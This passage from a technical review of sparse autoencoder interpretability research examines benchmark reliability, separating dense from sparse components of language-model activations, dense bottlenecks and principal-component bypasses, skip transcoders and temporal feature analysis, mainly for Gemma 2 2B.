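With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, the second score was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many latents were zeroed. Both tests also measure the effect of zeroing latents on a probe the researcher trained, so even a reliable version would not show how the language model uses a latent.

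A third measure, RAVEL, tests whether changing some latents changes one attribute the language model predicts for an entity without changing its other attributes. This is closer to a test of function, and part of its score was stable when Chanin repeated it with different random seeds. But RAVEL needs a language model to intervene on, so it can't be checked on artificial activations with known features. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets to test whether single latents or small groups of them match labelled properties.

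### Can a dense part be separated from a sparse part?

The standards so far take the dense subspace in isolation. In a real activation it comes mixed with sparse features, so a method must first work out which part of the activation belongs to which. Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, study when this is possible. In the notation used here, their model is

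x = Au + Bs

The activation x has n entries. A has r columns, the dense directions, and their coefficients u can all be nonzero. B has M columns, the sparse directions, and at most k of their coefficients s are nonzero. A and B are known, and the task is to find u and s.

The solution is unique if the dense subspace meets the span of any 2k sparse directions only at zero, and both A and every set of 2k columns of B are linearly independent. To see why, suppose that (u′, s′) also gives x. Then

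A(u − u′) = B(s′ − s)

The left side lies in the dense subspace, and the right side is a combination of at most 2k sparse directions. Both sides must be zero, so the solutions are the same. Tasissa and colleagues express the condition as a smallest principal angle greater than zero.

This condition is easy to meet in a large space. If the directions are in general position, it holds whenever r + 2k is at most n. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions (n), and 50 dense directions (r) with 80 active sparse features (k) would require only 210.

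When there is noise, the size of the angle also matters. A sparse direction at 5° to the dense subspace has only about 9% of its length (sin 5°) outside that subspace. Estimating its coefficient from that part magnifies any noise there by a factor of about 11.

Uniqueness doesn't provide a practical way to find the solution, since one would have to search through all possible sets of active features. Tasissa and colleagues therefore study an optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently:

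minimise ‖Gu‖² + ‖s‖₁ subject to x = Au + Bs

‖s‖₁ is the L1 penalty on s, and G is a fixed matrix that sets how heavily to penalise the dense coefficients. They prove that the true pair is the unique solution with probability at least 1 − e^(−β) if, among other conditions,

n − r ≥ C κ μ β² k log M

C is a constant, and κ and μ depend on the random distribution from which the parts of the sparse directions outside the dense subspace are drawn. The proof projects the dense subspace away, which leaves an ordinary sparse recovery problem in the remaining n − r dimensions. The inequality requires enough of those dimensions for k active features, so a small dense subspace makes recovery only slightly harder.

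The guarantee also requires the dense coefficients to be perpendicular to any change that the sparse part could compensate for. If the sparse directions span the whole activation space, as an SAE's dictionary normally does, the sparse part can compensate for any change, so only u = 0 meets the requirement. A second version of the theorem, with G = A, replaces this requirement with limits on the overlap between the two dictionaries, which become stricter as the dense coefficients get larger.

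Tasissa and colleagues tested the second version on random dictionaries with 100 sparse directions. They counted a run as successful if the relative error was at most 0.1% for both u and s. Runs succeeded less often when the number of dense directions was half the dimension of the space than when it was a tenth. These tests include components that are always present, but the solver received the correct dictionaries.

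### What changes when the dictionaries are unknown

An interpretability researcher has to learn both A and B from activations, so the central condition of these theorems fails. Two exact identities show what becomes ambiguous. For any invertible matrix R,

Au = (AR)(R⁻¹u)

This is a broader form of the rotation argument. Even separating the two parts perfectly determines only the span of the dense directions, unless we know something else about u.

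The sparse directions become ambiguous as well. For any matrix L of the right shape,

Au + Bs = A(u − Ls) + (B + AL)s

Any vector in the dense subspace can be added to a sparse direction without changing the sparse code, because the dense coefficients can correct for it. For example, let the dense direction be (1, 0) with coefficient u, and a sparse direction be (0, 1) with coefficient s. Replacing the sparse direction with (1, 1) and u with u − s gives the same activation, (u, s). The new sparse direction is 45° away from the true one, but the error and the number of active features are the same.

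Assuming that the true u and s are independent can resolve this second ambiguity. The altered dense coefficient u − s would then be correlated with s, so one could look for the version without that correlation. The assumption wouldn't determine the axes inside the dense subspace.

The learning problem also doesn't guarantee a positive angle between the two learned subspaces. A sparse dictionary can place latents inside the dense subspace, as the antipodal pairs in ordinary SAEs show. The two parts can then divide the same signal in many ways. The researcher must also choose r and k without knowing how many dense features there are. If r is too large, the dense part has room for sparse features too. Tasissa and colleagues trained an autoencoder to learn both dictionaries from images, but their recovery theorems don't cover it.

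### Benchmarks with known features

Artificial activations let researchers compare an SAE's latents directly with the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the largest standard test of this kind. The test has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 features are active at once. Some features are correlated, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is.

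The benchmark uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how closely the latents' directions match the features' directions. It pairs latents with features one to one so that their total absolute cosine similarity is as large as possible, then reports the average cosine of the pairs. It also uses the F1 score to measure how well each latent's activity predicts when its feature is present. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences during which the latent is active).

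Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own, had the best F1 score, about 0.88. Supervised linear probes on the same activations reached 0.974, so the activations contained most of the information the SAEs missed. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores.

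The gap between reconstruction and recovery was larger in other tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. But when all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 L1-penalized SAEs on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. The median cosine between a feature and its closest latent ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7 across settings, compared with roughly 0.35 for 256 random directions. Doubling the training time for one setting barely changed the result.

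The average latent in these SAEs was active in 23% to 48% of examples, even though each true feature was active in at most 1 in 32. Dense latents can therefore form when no true feature is dense. This finding comes from one basic SAE design and counts even extremely small values as active, so it doesn't overturn the results of the retraining experiment on Gemma 2 2B.

### Recovery and firing frequency

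Frequent features are usually easier to recover in these tests. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* varied how often the features occurred, every type of SAE captured only the most frequent ones. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, as a dictionary grows, it recovers the most prevalent features first and then progressively rarer ones.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, explain part of the reason. A feature that is active with probability p affects the decoder's average gradient only in proportion to p. Plain gradient descent would therefore learn an isolated feature with a density of 0.1% about 100 times more slowly than one with a density of 10%. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate. On a version of SynthSAEBench with one latent per feature, it outperformed the other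 SAEs overall and on the least frequent quarter of features.

This trend can't be extended to features that are nearly always on. The theorem about prevalent features assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, which is false for two features that are always on. Dense features provide plenty of training examples, but more examples don't help if every rotation fits them equally well. For features with normally distributed strengths, recovery of the directions must therefore get worse again somewhere between moderate density and 100%.

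None of these SAE benchmarks appears to test that range. The most frequent feature in SynthSAEBench fires with probability 0.4, and no feature takes negative values. If the firing probabilities are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a feature's rank, as the benchmark's settings suggest, only about 15 of the 16,384 features exceed the usual 10% threshold for density. Failing on all 15 would lower an average over 4,096 latents by at most 0.4%, so the overall scores barely reflect performance on dense features.

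A small change to SynthSAEBench, setting the firing probability of ten features to 1, would create the missing case. When a feature in the benchmark is on, its strength is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 to 5 and usually a much smaller spread, and any negative values are set to zero. The SAE's bias could absorb the ten features' average strengths, leaving variation that is almost exactly normal. Activations alone would then be enough to recover the ten-dimensional span but not the ten directions. A test of directions would need features whose strengths are clearly not normal, and a test of function would need a network that uses the features.

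## What happens when a dense bottleneck is added beside the sparse dictionary?

If a sparse dictionary represents dense features badly, one remedy is to give those features a separate path. Deng, Jin and colleagues tried this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, placing a dense bottleneck, a small linear path with no sparsity constraint, in parallel with a standard SAE. They hypothesize that activations contain a low-rank component that the model needs but that doesn't suit a sparse code, and that this component is a major source of dense latents.

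### The linear path

With such a path, the reconstruction has the form

x̂ = b + W_up W_down x + W_dec f

W_down maps the n-dimensional activation to r numbers, and W_up maps these back to n dimensions. The path's output therefore always lies in an r-dimensional subspace, but all r numbers can be nonzero on every token. The code f comes from the sparse part, which was a BatchTopK SAE in some experiments and a Matryoshka SAE in others.

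Deng and colleagues report their main results for r = 24. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the bottleneck's two matrices have 2 × 24 × 2,304 = 110,592 weights. Adding 24 latents to the SAE would take the same number of weights, which is about 0.15% of the weights in an SAE with 16,384 latents.

The sparse encoder in a design like this can receive either the full activation or the remainder, x − W_up W_down x. The paper describes the dense structure as "absorbed before sparse reconstruction", which fits the remainder more naturally. An encoder that receives the full activation can do everything that one on the remainder can, because

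W_enc (x − W_up W_down x) = (W_enc − W_enc W_up W_down) x

and the matrix on the right is just another set of encoder weights. The reverse isn't true. If the path is an exact projection onto its subspace, the remainder contains nothing from that subspace, and no sparse latent can respond to it.

In either design, dictionary latents for directions that the linear path already reconstructs are of little benefit, because each would use up one of a limited number of active slots without reducing the error.

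The path's low rank is the main thing that stops it from absorbing sparse features as well. With r = 2,304, it could copy the whole activation and leave nothing for the dictionary to reconstruct. With a small r, it reduces squared error most by reproducing high-variance directions. A feature that has strength a on a share p of tokens and is zero on the rest has variance a²p(1 − p). At equal strength, a feature present on 50% of tokens has about 50 times the variance of one present on 0.5%, so the path will usually reproduce the dense feature rather than the sparse one.

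The dense bottleneck can still capture a rare feature if the feature is strong enough. A feature with a strength of 100 on one token in 128 has a variance of about 78, compared with 0.25 for a feature with a strength of 1 on half of all tokens. Delisle and Tan found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. The first principal component of its middle layer held 76.5% of the variance in short Wikipedia passages, but only 14.9% when they left out special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text.

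Deng and colleagues identify the absorbed component with the top principal components and the outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with unusually large values. A linear autoencoder trained by itself on squared error would also learn the top principal components, whether the variance came from dense features or from a few extreme tokens. The match therefore shows only that the bottleneck found high-variance directions. Connecting these directions with dense features requires evidence from the bottleneck's effect on the dictionary.

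### Fewer dense latents

The rank-24 bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. This is consistent with the retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues, who removed the span of known dense latents. Deng and colleagues instead learned the subspace through a linear path.

The results on where the dense latents lie are harder to reconcile, because most of the latents that Sun and colleagues studied were largely outside the top five principal components. If the bottleneck's subspace is close to the top 24 components, most of the missing latents may have covered components 6 to 24. The number of missing latents is consistent with this, since 48 latents can form antipodal pairs along 24 lines. Alternatively, the bottleneck may have changed the rest of the dictionary indirectly, by freeing active latents for other uses.

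A lower count of dense latents is not an improvement by itself. DeepMind's penalty on frequent latents also lowered the count, possibly by splitting dense features into latents that activate less often. A dense bottleneck can represent the dense information separately, so the dictionary has less need to split it.

Deng and colleagues also report better scores on two standard tests, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, for both types of SAE at matched sparsity. The sparse probing result deserves more weight because that test did better in Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks.

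Matching sparsity also favors the SAE with a bottleneck if only the sparse latents are counted. An SAE with an L0 of 40 and a rank-24 bottleneck represents each token with 64 numbers. A stricter test would compare it to an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 64, although a sparse code also conveys information through which latents are active.

### Removing a principal component before training

Delisle and Tan tested a simpler version of the idea, with one fixed direction instead of 24 learned ones. They computed the first principal component v₁ of the activations, removed it, trained a TopK SAE on the remainder, and then added the component back to the SAE's output:

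x̂ = μ + b_dec + W_dec f(Q(x − μ)) + P(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, P = v₁v₁ᵀ projects onto the component, and Q = I − P removes it. This path, called a bypass, can't gradually absorb other features because v₁ is fixed before SAE training starts.

The bypass made the most influential latents much more reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's latents by how much setting each one to zero raised the language model's loss. They checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained with a different random seed. In the models where the first component dominates, the share with a match was 4% to 39.5% without the bypass and 73% to 99.5% with it.

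The bypass also freed active latents. In ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with extremely large activations were at least slightly aligned with the first component. In Qwen, about 27 were aligned this way on ordinary tokens too, and the bypass reduced the reconstruction error outside the first component by 33.9%. It also reduced the rise in the model's loss from using the SAE's reconstruction by 44%.

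The bypass carries one extra number per token, so Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with 63 sparse latents instead of 64. The bypass kept more than 99% of its improvement in Qwen and about 68% in Gemma 2 2B. In a separate experiment on an image model, bypassing a random direction didn't reduce the error, so the benefit depends on which direction is bypassed.

For Gemma 2 2B, however, the gains were small. The error outside the first component fell by 1.2%, and the share of reproducible latents among the top 50 rose from 87% to 93.5%. Sparse probing accuracy with 20 latents changed by 0.26 percentage points, within the margin of error. Automatically written explanations became slightly worse at predicting when the most influential latents fire.

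These SAEs were for layer 13 and were smaller than most public ones, so the comparison with layer 12 is not exact. But it suggests that Deng and colleagues' improvements came mostly from the other directions in the bottleneck.

A high rank doesn't seem necessary for reproducible latents. Delisle and Tan removed between one and 50 principal components from the activations of Pythia-160M. Removing the first raised the share of reproducible latents in the top 50 from 4% to 86%. With two to 50 removed, the share stayed between 74% and 90%, with no clear trend. The experiment didn't count dense latents, whose number might well depend more on rank.

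A high-rank linear path would also be a poor replacement for the dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, a fixed set of 64 further principal components explained about 48% of the variance left over after the first principal component, while an SAE with 64 active latents explained about 79% of it.

Other ways of handling the dominant component also have drawbacks. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to have similar variance before training, reduced the error outside the first component by about 39% in Qwen but increased it slightly in Gemma 2 2B. When tokens with extreme activations were left out of the training data, the resulting SAE for Gemma 2 2B failed badly on those tokens. Its squared error over all tokens was more than six times the total variance.

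Some of the benefit doesn't require a separate path. When latents aligned with the first component were left out of the ranking, between 77.5% and 96% of the remaining top 50 were reproducible, without retraining. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the reproducible share from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed the reconstruction. The penalty favours a latent that points straight along the component, because a tilted latent needs a larger value to cover the same distance. This works for one dominant direction, but with several dense features an L1 penalty can favour rotated axes, as in the earlier example with two features.

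### Does the model need the absorbed component?

Deng and colleagues call the absorbed component a computational scaffold and argue that the model depends on it. When they removed it from the activations, next-token cross-entropy rose to 7.5 times its normal value. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span a nearly identical subspace, raised cross-entropy to only 2.8 times its normal value.

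Delisle and Tan measured a normal loss of about 3.0 for Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, using natural logarithms. At these multiples, the two ablations would give losses of 22.5 and 8.4. A model that gave each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5.

Removing the scaffold therefore makes the model far worse than random guessing if its normal loss is above about 1.7. A model that had only lost information could become less certain and guess common words. To do worse than random guessing, it must be confident in wrong answers. The removal seems to give the later layers inputs they can't handle, so the factor of 7.5 doesn't measure how much information the scaffold contains.

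How far each ablation moves the activations from their usual range can't alone explain why their effects differ. The top 24 principal components contain at least as much variance as any other 24-dimensional subspace, so on the data used to compute them, projecting them out moves the activations at least as far, in mean squared distance, as projecting out any other subspace of that size. Projecting out the principal components still did much less damage than the other ablation.

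The later layers may depend on particular values being present. Delisle and Tan tested this for the first principal component. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing its value with the overall average raised the loss from 3.004 to 3.188, but replacing it with the average for the same position in the text raised the loss only to 3.007. Almost all of the increase therefore came from losing values that can be predicted from position alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, and the position average did not raise it.

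Such a component is important for the model's computation but carries little information about the text. The large values underlying it create attention sinks. Replacing these values with an average breaks the sinks, even if the values are nearly the same in every text.

This isn't true of Qwen-2.5-7B, where the overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and the position average still raised it to 4.44.

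Repeating the rank-24 ablation with position averages would show how much of the damage comes from variation between texts. Another test would replace each token's component with another token's, which keeps the values within their normal range. The choice of replacement can greatly affect the results. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by replacing each latent's value with random draws from its own values, and only 4% of the top 50 were reproducible. That figure rose to 83% when they replaced values only on tokens where the latent was already active.

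### Why would two similar subspaces differ so much?

Two 24-dimensional subspaces can be very similar on average and still differ in a direction the model depends on heavily. If they share 23 directions and their remaining directions are perpendicular, the average cosine of their principal angles is 23/24, or about 0.96.

Small angles can also matter when some values are very large. Suppose that on one token the activation is 100 along one direction and close to zero along a second, where values are typically around 1. Projecting out exactly the first direction removes only the 100. Projecting out a direction tilted by 1° towards the second also removes nearly all of the 100, but the ablation adds about −1.7 along the second direction, where there was almost nothing before.

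The method of removal can add to the difference. Subtracting the bottleneck's output, W_up W_down x, projects out its subspace only if W_up W_down is an orthogonal projection, which it need not be when the two matrices are learned separately. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the average activation first, so ablating principal components can leave the average in place, while subtracting the output of a bottleneck applied to the uncentered x would remove part of it. That part can be large, since the average activation in Pythia-1.4B has a cosine of 0.949 with the first principal component.

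Finally, the later layers don't respond equally to every direction. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, measured this at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They estimated the average Jacobian

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

This matrix describes how a small change in the activation h changes the final layer's state, averaged over 1,000 short texts and positions within them. Its singular values measure how much the later layers amplify different directions. They fall off rapidly, so a few directions account for most of the effect on the final layer.

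If the later layers amplify one direction 20 times as much as another, a small tilt towards it can cause most of the change in the final state. For an activation of strength 1 along the weakly amplified direction, removing it exactly changes the final state by 1 unit. Removing its component along a direction tilted 5° towards the strongly amplified one changes the final state by about 2 units. Ordinary measures of the angle between subspaces ignore this amplification, so comparing how the Jacobian J acts on the two removed components would be more informative. However, a Jacobian describes small changes and may not predict the effect of removing 24 large directions.

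Noroozi and colleagues also used the Jacobian to prepare activations for an SAE, keeping the 1,536 directions that the later layers amplify most and discarding the other 768. Probes on these reduced activations did better on SAEBench than probes on the originals. The reduction slightly helped the researchers' new type of SAE when few latents could be active, but not when more could. This method selects directions by their effect on the output, while a bottleneck trained for reconstruction selects them largely by variance. The researchers stress that variance and effect on the output are not directly related, so a high-variance subspace is not necessarily the one that affects the output most.

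### Do the sparse latents already contain it?

Deng and colleagues argue that sparse dictionaries also encode the scaffold, but inefficiently. When they ablated the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with it, the cross-entropy rose to 2.9 times its normal value, compared with 7.5 times when they removed the scaffold itself. This suggests that the dictionary's other latents still encode much of the scaffold.

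But the 2.9 is almost the same as the 2.8 from removing the top 24 principal components. If 2.8 is the better estimate of the subspace's importance, the 787 latents may account for nearly all of it. The argument that still more latents encode the same component depends on the factor of 7.5, which may partly reflect how the ablation disrupts the model. In either case, 787 latents for 24 dimensions is about 33 per dimension, which supports the claim that the sparse code is inefficient.

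Ablating aligned latents is also an imprecise way to remove a subspace, because it removes the part of each partly aligned latent that lies outside the subspace. In their SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Delisle and Tan ablated 585 latents at once that were unusually well aligned with the first principal component, which raised the loss by 0.98. Removing only the parts along the component raised it by 0.19, while removing only the parts outside it raised it by 0.78, so most of the increase came from removing other directions.

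The same could be true of the 787 latents. To measure how much of the scaffold they carry, one could split each latent's contribution into a part inside the 24-dimensional subspace and a part outside it, then remove each part separately.

### Information about the topic

The scaffold also seems to contain information about a text's topic. Deng and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Topic classification was 98.7% accurate with the activations intact. Removing the scaffold reduced accuracy to chance, while ablating 2,048 topic-aligned sparse latents barely changed it.

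This would be surprising if the scaffold were only a mechanism for attention sinks. If the scaffold does carry topic information, that information is probably in directions other than the first principal component. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text classification tasks, including sorting news articles by subject. For Gemma 2 2B, accuracy averaged 86.0% with or without the first component. A probe on that component alone reached only 39.7%, not far above guessing.

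What a fall to chance means depends on whether researchers retrain the classifier. A classifier trained on intact activations may fail on altered ones because its inputs have shifted, even if the remaining dimensions still contain the topic. If a new classifier trained on the altered activations also does no better than chance, then the other 2,280 dimensions contain no topic information that this kind of classifier can use. This would be far stronger evidence that the information is in the scaffold.

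The improvement in sparse probing makes it less likely that the remainder has lost all topic information. Sparse probing tests use the sparse latents and commonly include topic classification. If those latents received only a remainder with no topic information, their topic classification scores should fall. Either the sparse encoder still has access to the full activation, or a good deal of topic information survives outside the scaffold.

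Unchanged accuracy after ablating 2,048 latents is similarly ambiguous. It would be expected in an SAE with a bottleneck, because the linear path would still supply the topic. Without a bottleneck, it would mean that the dictionary spreads the topic over even more latents, which is better evidence of redundancy.

Sun and colleagues also found dense latents that seem to follow the topic in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, including layer 12, but the meaning of those latents changed from passage to passage. A classifier that works across many separate questions needs directions with a stable meaning. The scaffold may therefore contain a different kind of topic signal, or a stable one alongside the changing one.

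### Individual directions

Even if the bottleneck finds the right subspace, its 24 coordinates don't have to match 24 features. An invertible change of coordinates inside the path doesn't change its output, so training on reconstruction gives no reason to interpret a single column of W_up as a feature. Choosing perpendicular axes ordered by variance would only give principal components again. The bottleneck therefore provides evidence about the subspace, but this evidence doesn't meet the standard for recovering individual directions.

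The outlier dimensions are a partial exception, because a single coordinate with extreme values stands out whichever axes the bottleneck uses. However, researchers can find these dimensions without training an autoencoder.

Delisle and Tan studied what the first principal component encodes, since it is the easiest direction to study alone. In Pythia-1.4B, its value had a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, it explained 19% of the variance in log position, 15% in how surprising the next token was and 2% in the entropy of the prediction. The best of 32 random directions did about as well on all three, probably because a random direction also picks up some of a component this large. The first component seems to represent little more than the length of the activation vector.

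Finding out which layers depend on such a direction can help show what it does. In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan removed the first component from the output of the MLP block in layer 1, one of the early blocks that write most strongly along it. The loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9. Restoring the component's original value at layer 16 left the loss at 10.8, so the damage had already happened between layers 1 and 16.

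In Gemma 2 2B, removing the component from the outputs of the two corresponding blocks had almost no effect. Repeating the experiment with the whole 24-dimensional scaffold would show which parts of the network write it and which depend on it, regardless of the axes chosen within it.

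## Which other architectures keep a part that is not sparse?

Several designs, including the dense bottleneck, exempt part of the model from the sparsity constraint. Some add a non-sparse term to a sparse one. Others put non-sparse layers around a sparse code or a sparse choice between linear maps. Most reconstruct the network more accurately than a purely sparse model, but this doesn't show what the non-sparse part contains.

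### Skip transcoders

A transcoder uses sparse latents to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from the input x to the predicted output ŷ:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

W_skip is a matrix with no limit on its rank. Unlike a full-rank path in an SAE, it can't do the whole task by itself, because the MLP's output is not a linear function of its input.

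The path is meant to model the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. Without it, a small change in x can move the predicted output only along the decoder directions of the active latents. With 32 active latents, that allows movement in at most 32 dimensions, while the real MLP's output can move in many more. McDougall and colleagues add that the path can carry features through from earlier layers, so the latents can be used mainly for what is new or non-linear.

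Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders of three sizes and found that skip transcoders offered the best trade-off between interpretability scores and increase in the language model's loss. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted skip transcoders because ordinary and skip transcoders both had more interpretable latents than SAEs on average, and because the skip transcoder's linear path fixed the ordinary transcoder's occasional weakness in reconstruction.

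The gain in interpretability therefore seems to come from predicting a computation, and the gain in accuracy from the linear path. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports the first claim. It used a test network in which every MLP output is an exact sparse sum of known vectors, so an SAE could have represented the outputs perfectly. Transcoders still beat SAEs on every metric, with 4 or 16 active latents and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training.

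Skip transcoders are now a standard option. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders on every layer of five Gemma 3 models (270 million to 27 billion parameters), with and without the linear path. At a given L0, the path reduced the unexplained variance of both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

### Can the linear path hide computation?

A linear path can make dense latents disappear without explaining them. Take a neuron that outputs ReLU(x), and suppose x is positive on 80% of tokens. An ordinary transcoder needs a latent that fires on those 80%. But it is also true that

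ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x)

so a skip transcoder can send x through the linear path and add a latent that fires only when x is negative, on 20% of tokens. Both versions are exact, and a sparsity penalty favours the second. Its latent fires precisely when the network's own neuron is off. The neuron's activity is now part of W_skip, mixed with whatever else the path carries.

This matters more for a transcoder than for an SAE, because a transcoder models a computation and can give the right outputs by the wrong steps. An SAE models a representation, where "much can be forgiven", according to a research note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, because features are only a basis for describing activations.

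*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network that computes with true and false values to show that a cross-layer transcoder could replace a computation with several successive steps by a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behaviour. A chain of skip paths has a similar structure to a cross-layer transcoder, because each latent's output passes through the linear paths of later layers as though the latent had decoders there too. The paper's result isn't about skip paths, however.

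The most direct evidence comes from attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In the transcoder section of a 2025 post by researchers from five organisations, Shabalin, Paulo and three co-authors use a replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output runs through latents rather than unexplained errors.

On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders at the same sparsity, but generally had worse replacement scores, except when very few latents were active. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, skip transcoders seemed to have some advantage.

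Shabalin and colleagues suspect that the skip path passes on errors from earlier layers. Its input x is the sum of what earlier latents explain and an error e that they don't, so its output includes W_skip e. This term improves the reconstruction but does not count toward the replacement score, because no latent accounts for it.

They also fine-tuned a GPT-2 skip transcoder to match the language model's predictions. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the original ones, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

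McDougall and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. On one prompt for Gemma 3 1B, graphs with the linear path needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the total influence. The two findings are compatible, since the path can perform computation that latents would otherwise perform.

Paulo and colleagues didn't interpret the skip path and left a singular value decomposition of W_skip for future work. Like principal component analysis, that decomposition could give definite axes that aren't the network's features.

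### Temporal feature analysis

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) separates what a token's activation shares with earlier tokens from what is new. An ordinary SAE's objective treats each token independently, although neighbouring activations are strongly related. In two language models, the activations of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

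Some of that overlap would occur by chance. Five hundred vectors can span 500 dimensions, which would contain about 22% of the squared length of a random vector in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The 80% is far higher.

The researchers also found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text. This is a problem for an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, because the same number has to represent more and more information.

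Their method, temporal feature analysis, writes the activation at position t as

x_t ≈ D z_p + D z_n

z_p = Attention(φ(Dᵀx_t); φ(Dᵀx_1), …, φ(Dᵀx_(t−1)))

z_n = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − D z_p))

Both parts share the dictionary D, and φ is a simple encoder. The attention layer combines the codes of earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that match the current one. The result, z_p, is the predictable part and can have any number of active entries. The new part, z_n, is an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK code for the remainder.

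"Predictable" is a slightly generous name. The current activation helps choose the weights, so the model is not forecasting x_t from the past alone.

Lubana and colleagues trained the temporal model on one billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed them about as well as an SAE did. On web text, it and a BatchTopK SAE each explained 79% of the variance.

The predictable part contributed about 80% of the reconstruction's length on web text, but by itself it explained only 17% of the variance, while the sparse part explained 66%. A part can add much length and explain little variance because a constant vector can be long but has no variance. Any average of earlier activations contains what all activations have in common, so some of the 80% may be a fixed offset that is the same whatever the text.

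How much variance each part explains also depends on training. A version with only the predictable part explained 40% of the variance on web text, more than twice the 17% that this part explained in the full model. In the full model, the sparse part evidently represented much of what the predictable part could have.

Lubana and colleagues describe training as a competition between the two parts, in which the sparse part dominates at first and the predictable part later takes over. In many Llama runs, the sparse part then suddenly took over again and made the predictable part useless. Replacing TopK with BatchTopK stopped this, but they propose separate losses for the two parts as a more principled remedy.

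### What the predictable part captured

The predictable code mostly follows slow changes in the activations. Lubana and colleagues split each sequence of activations into slow and fast components with equal energy, then measured how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens in each learned code matched the pattern in each component, where 1 means the patterns are the same. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while the sparse code scored 0.19 with the slow component and 0.75 with the fast one. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one.

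In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. SAE codes showed little of this difference. The researchers subtracted the average code first, so a constant offset can't explain the result.

They also tested sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Clustering the predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading, while clustering the SAE codes grouped them by the misleading one. In a larger test, the similarity between the subject's and the verb's predictable codes barely differed between 50 such sentences and their 50 unambiguous versions. This is weaker evidence, because a slowly changing code might give neighbouring words similar values even if it did not reflect the grammar.

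The one causal test used random walks on a small graph. Each node was labelled with an ordinary word, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the 500-token walk in its input. The predictable codes reproduced the graph's layout clearly, while SAE codes did so only partly. The researchers then replaced the last token's representation with that of another node. When they used the predictable code to do this, the model's next-word predictions changed to fit the new node for 4 of the 9 nodes. No other code worked for any node.

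In conversations, a two-dimensional map of the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's. This separation appeared in tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, although the researchers had trained only on the base version.

These results show that the predictable part holds meaningful information, but that information isn't necessarily dense in the sense used for latents. If 1% of texts are in Spanish, a feature for Spanish has a density of only about 1%, yet within a Spanish text it is predictable at almost every token. A feature for content words is present on a large share of tokens but is often hard to predict from the context. The topic register that Sun and colleagues proposed for Gemma 2 2B would be both dense and predictable, since it is always in use and changes slowly.

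The method might also suit some layers better than others. At layer 26 of Llama, about four-fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed for the next prediction.

### Feature identity and feature integration

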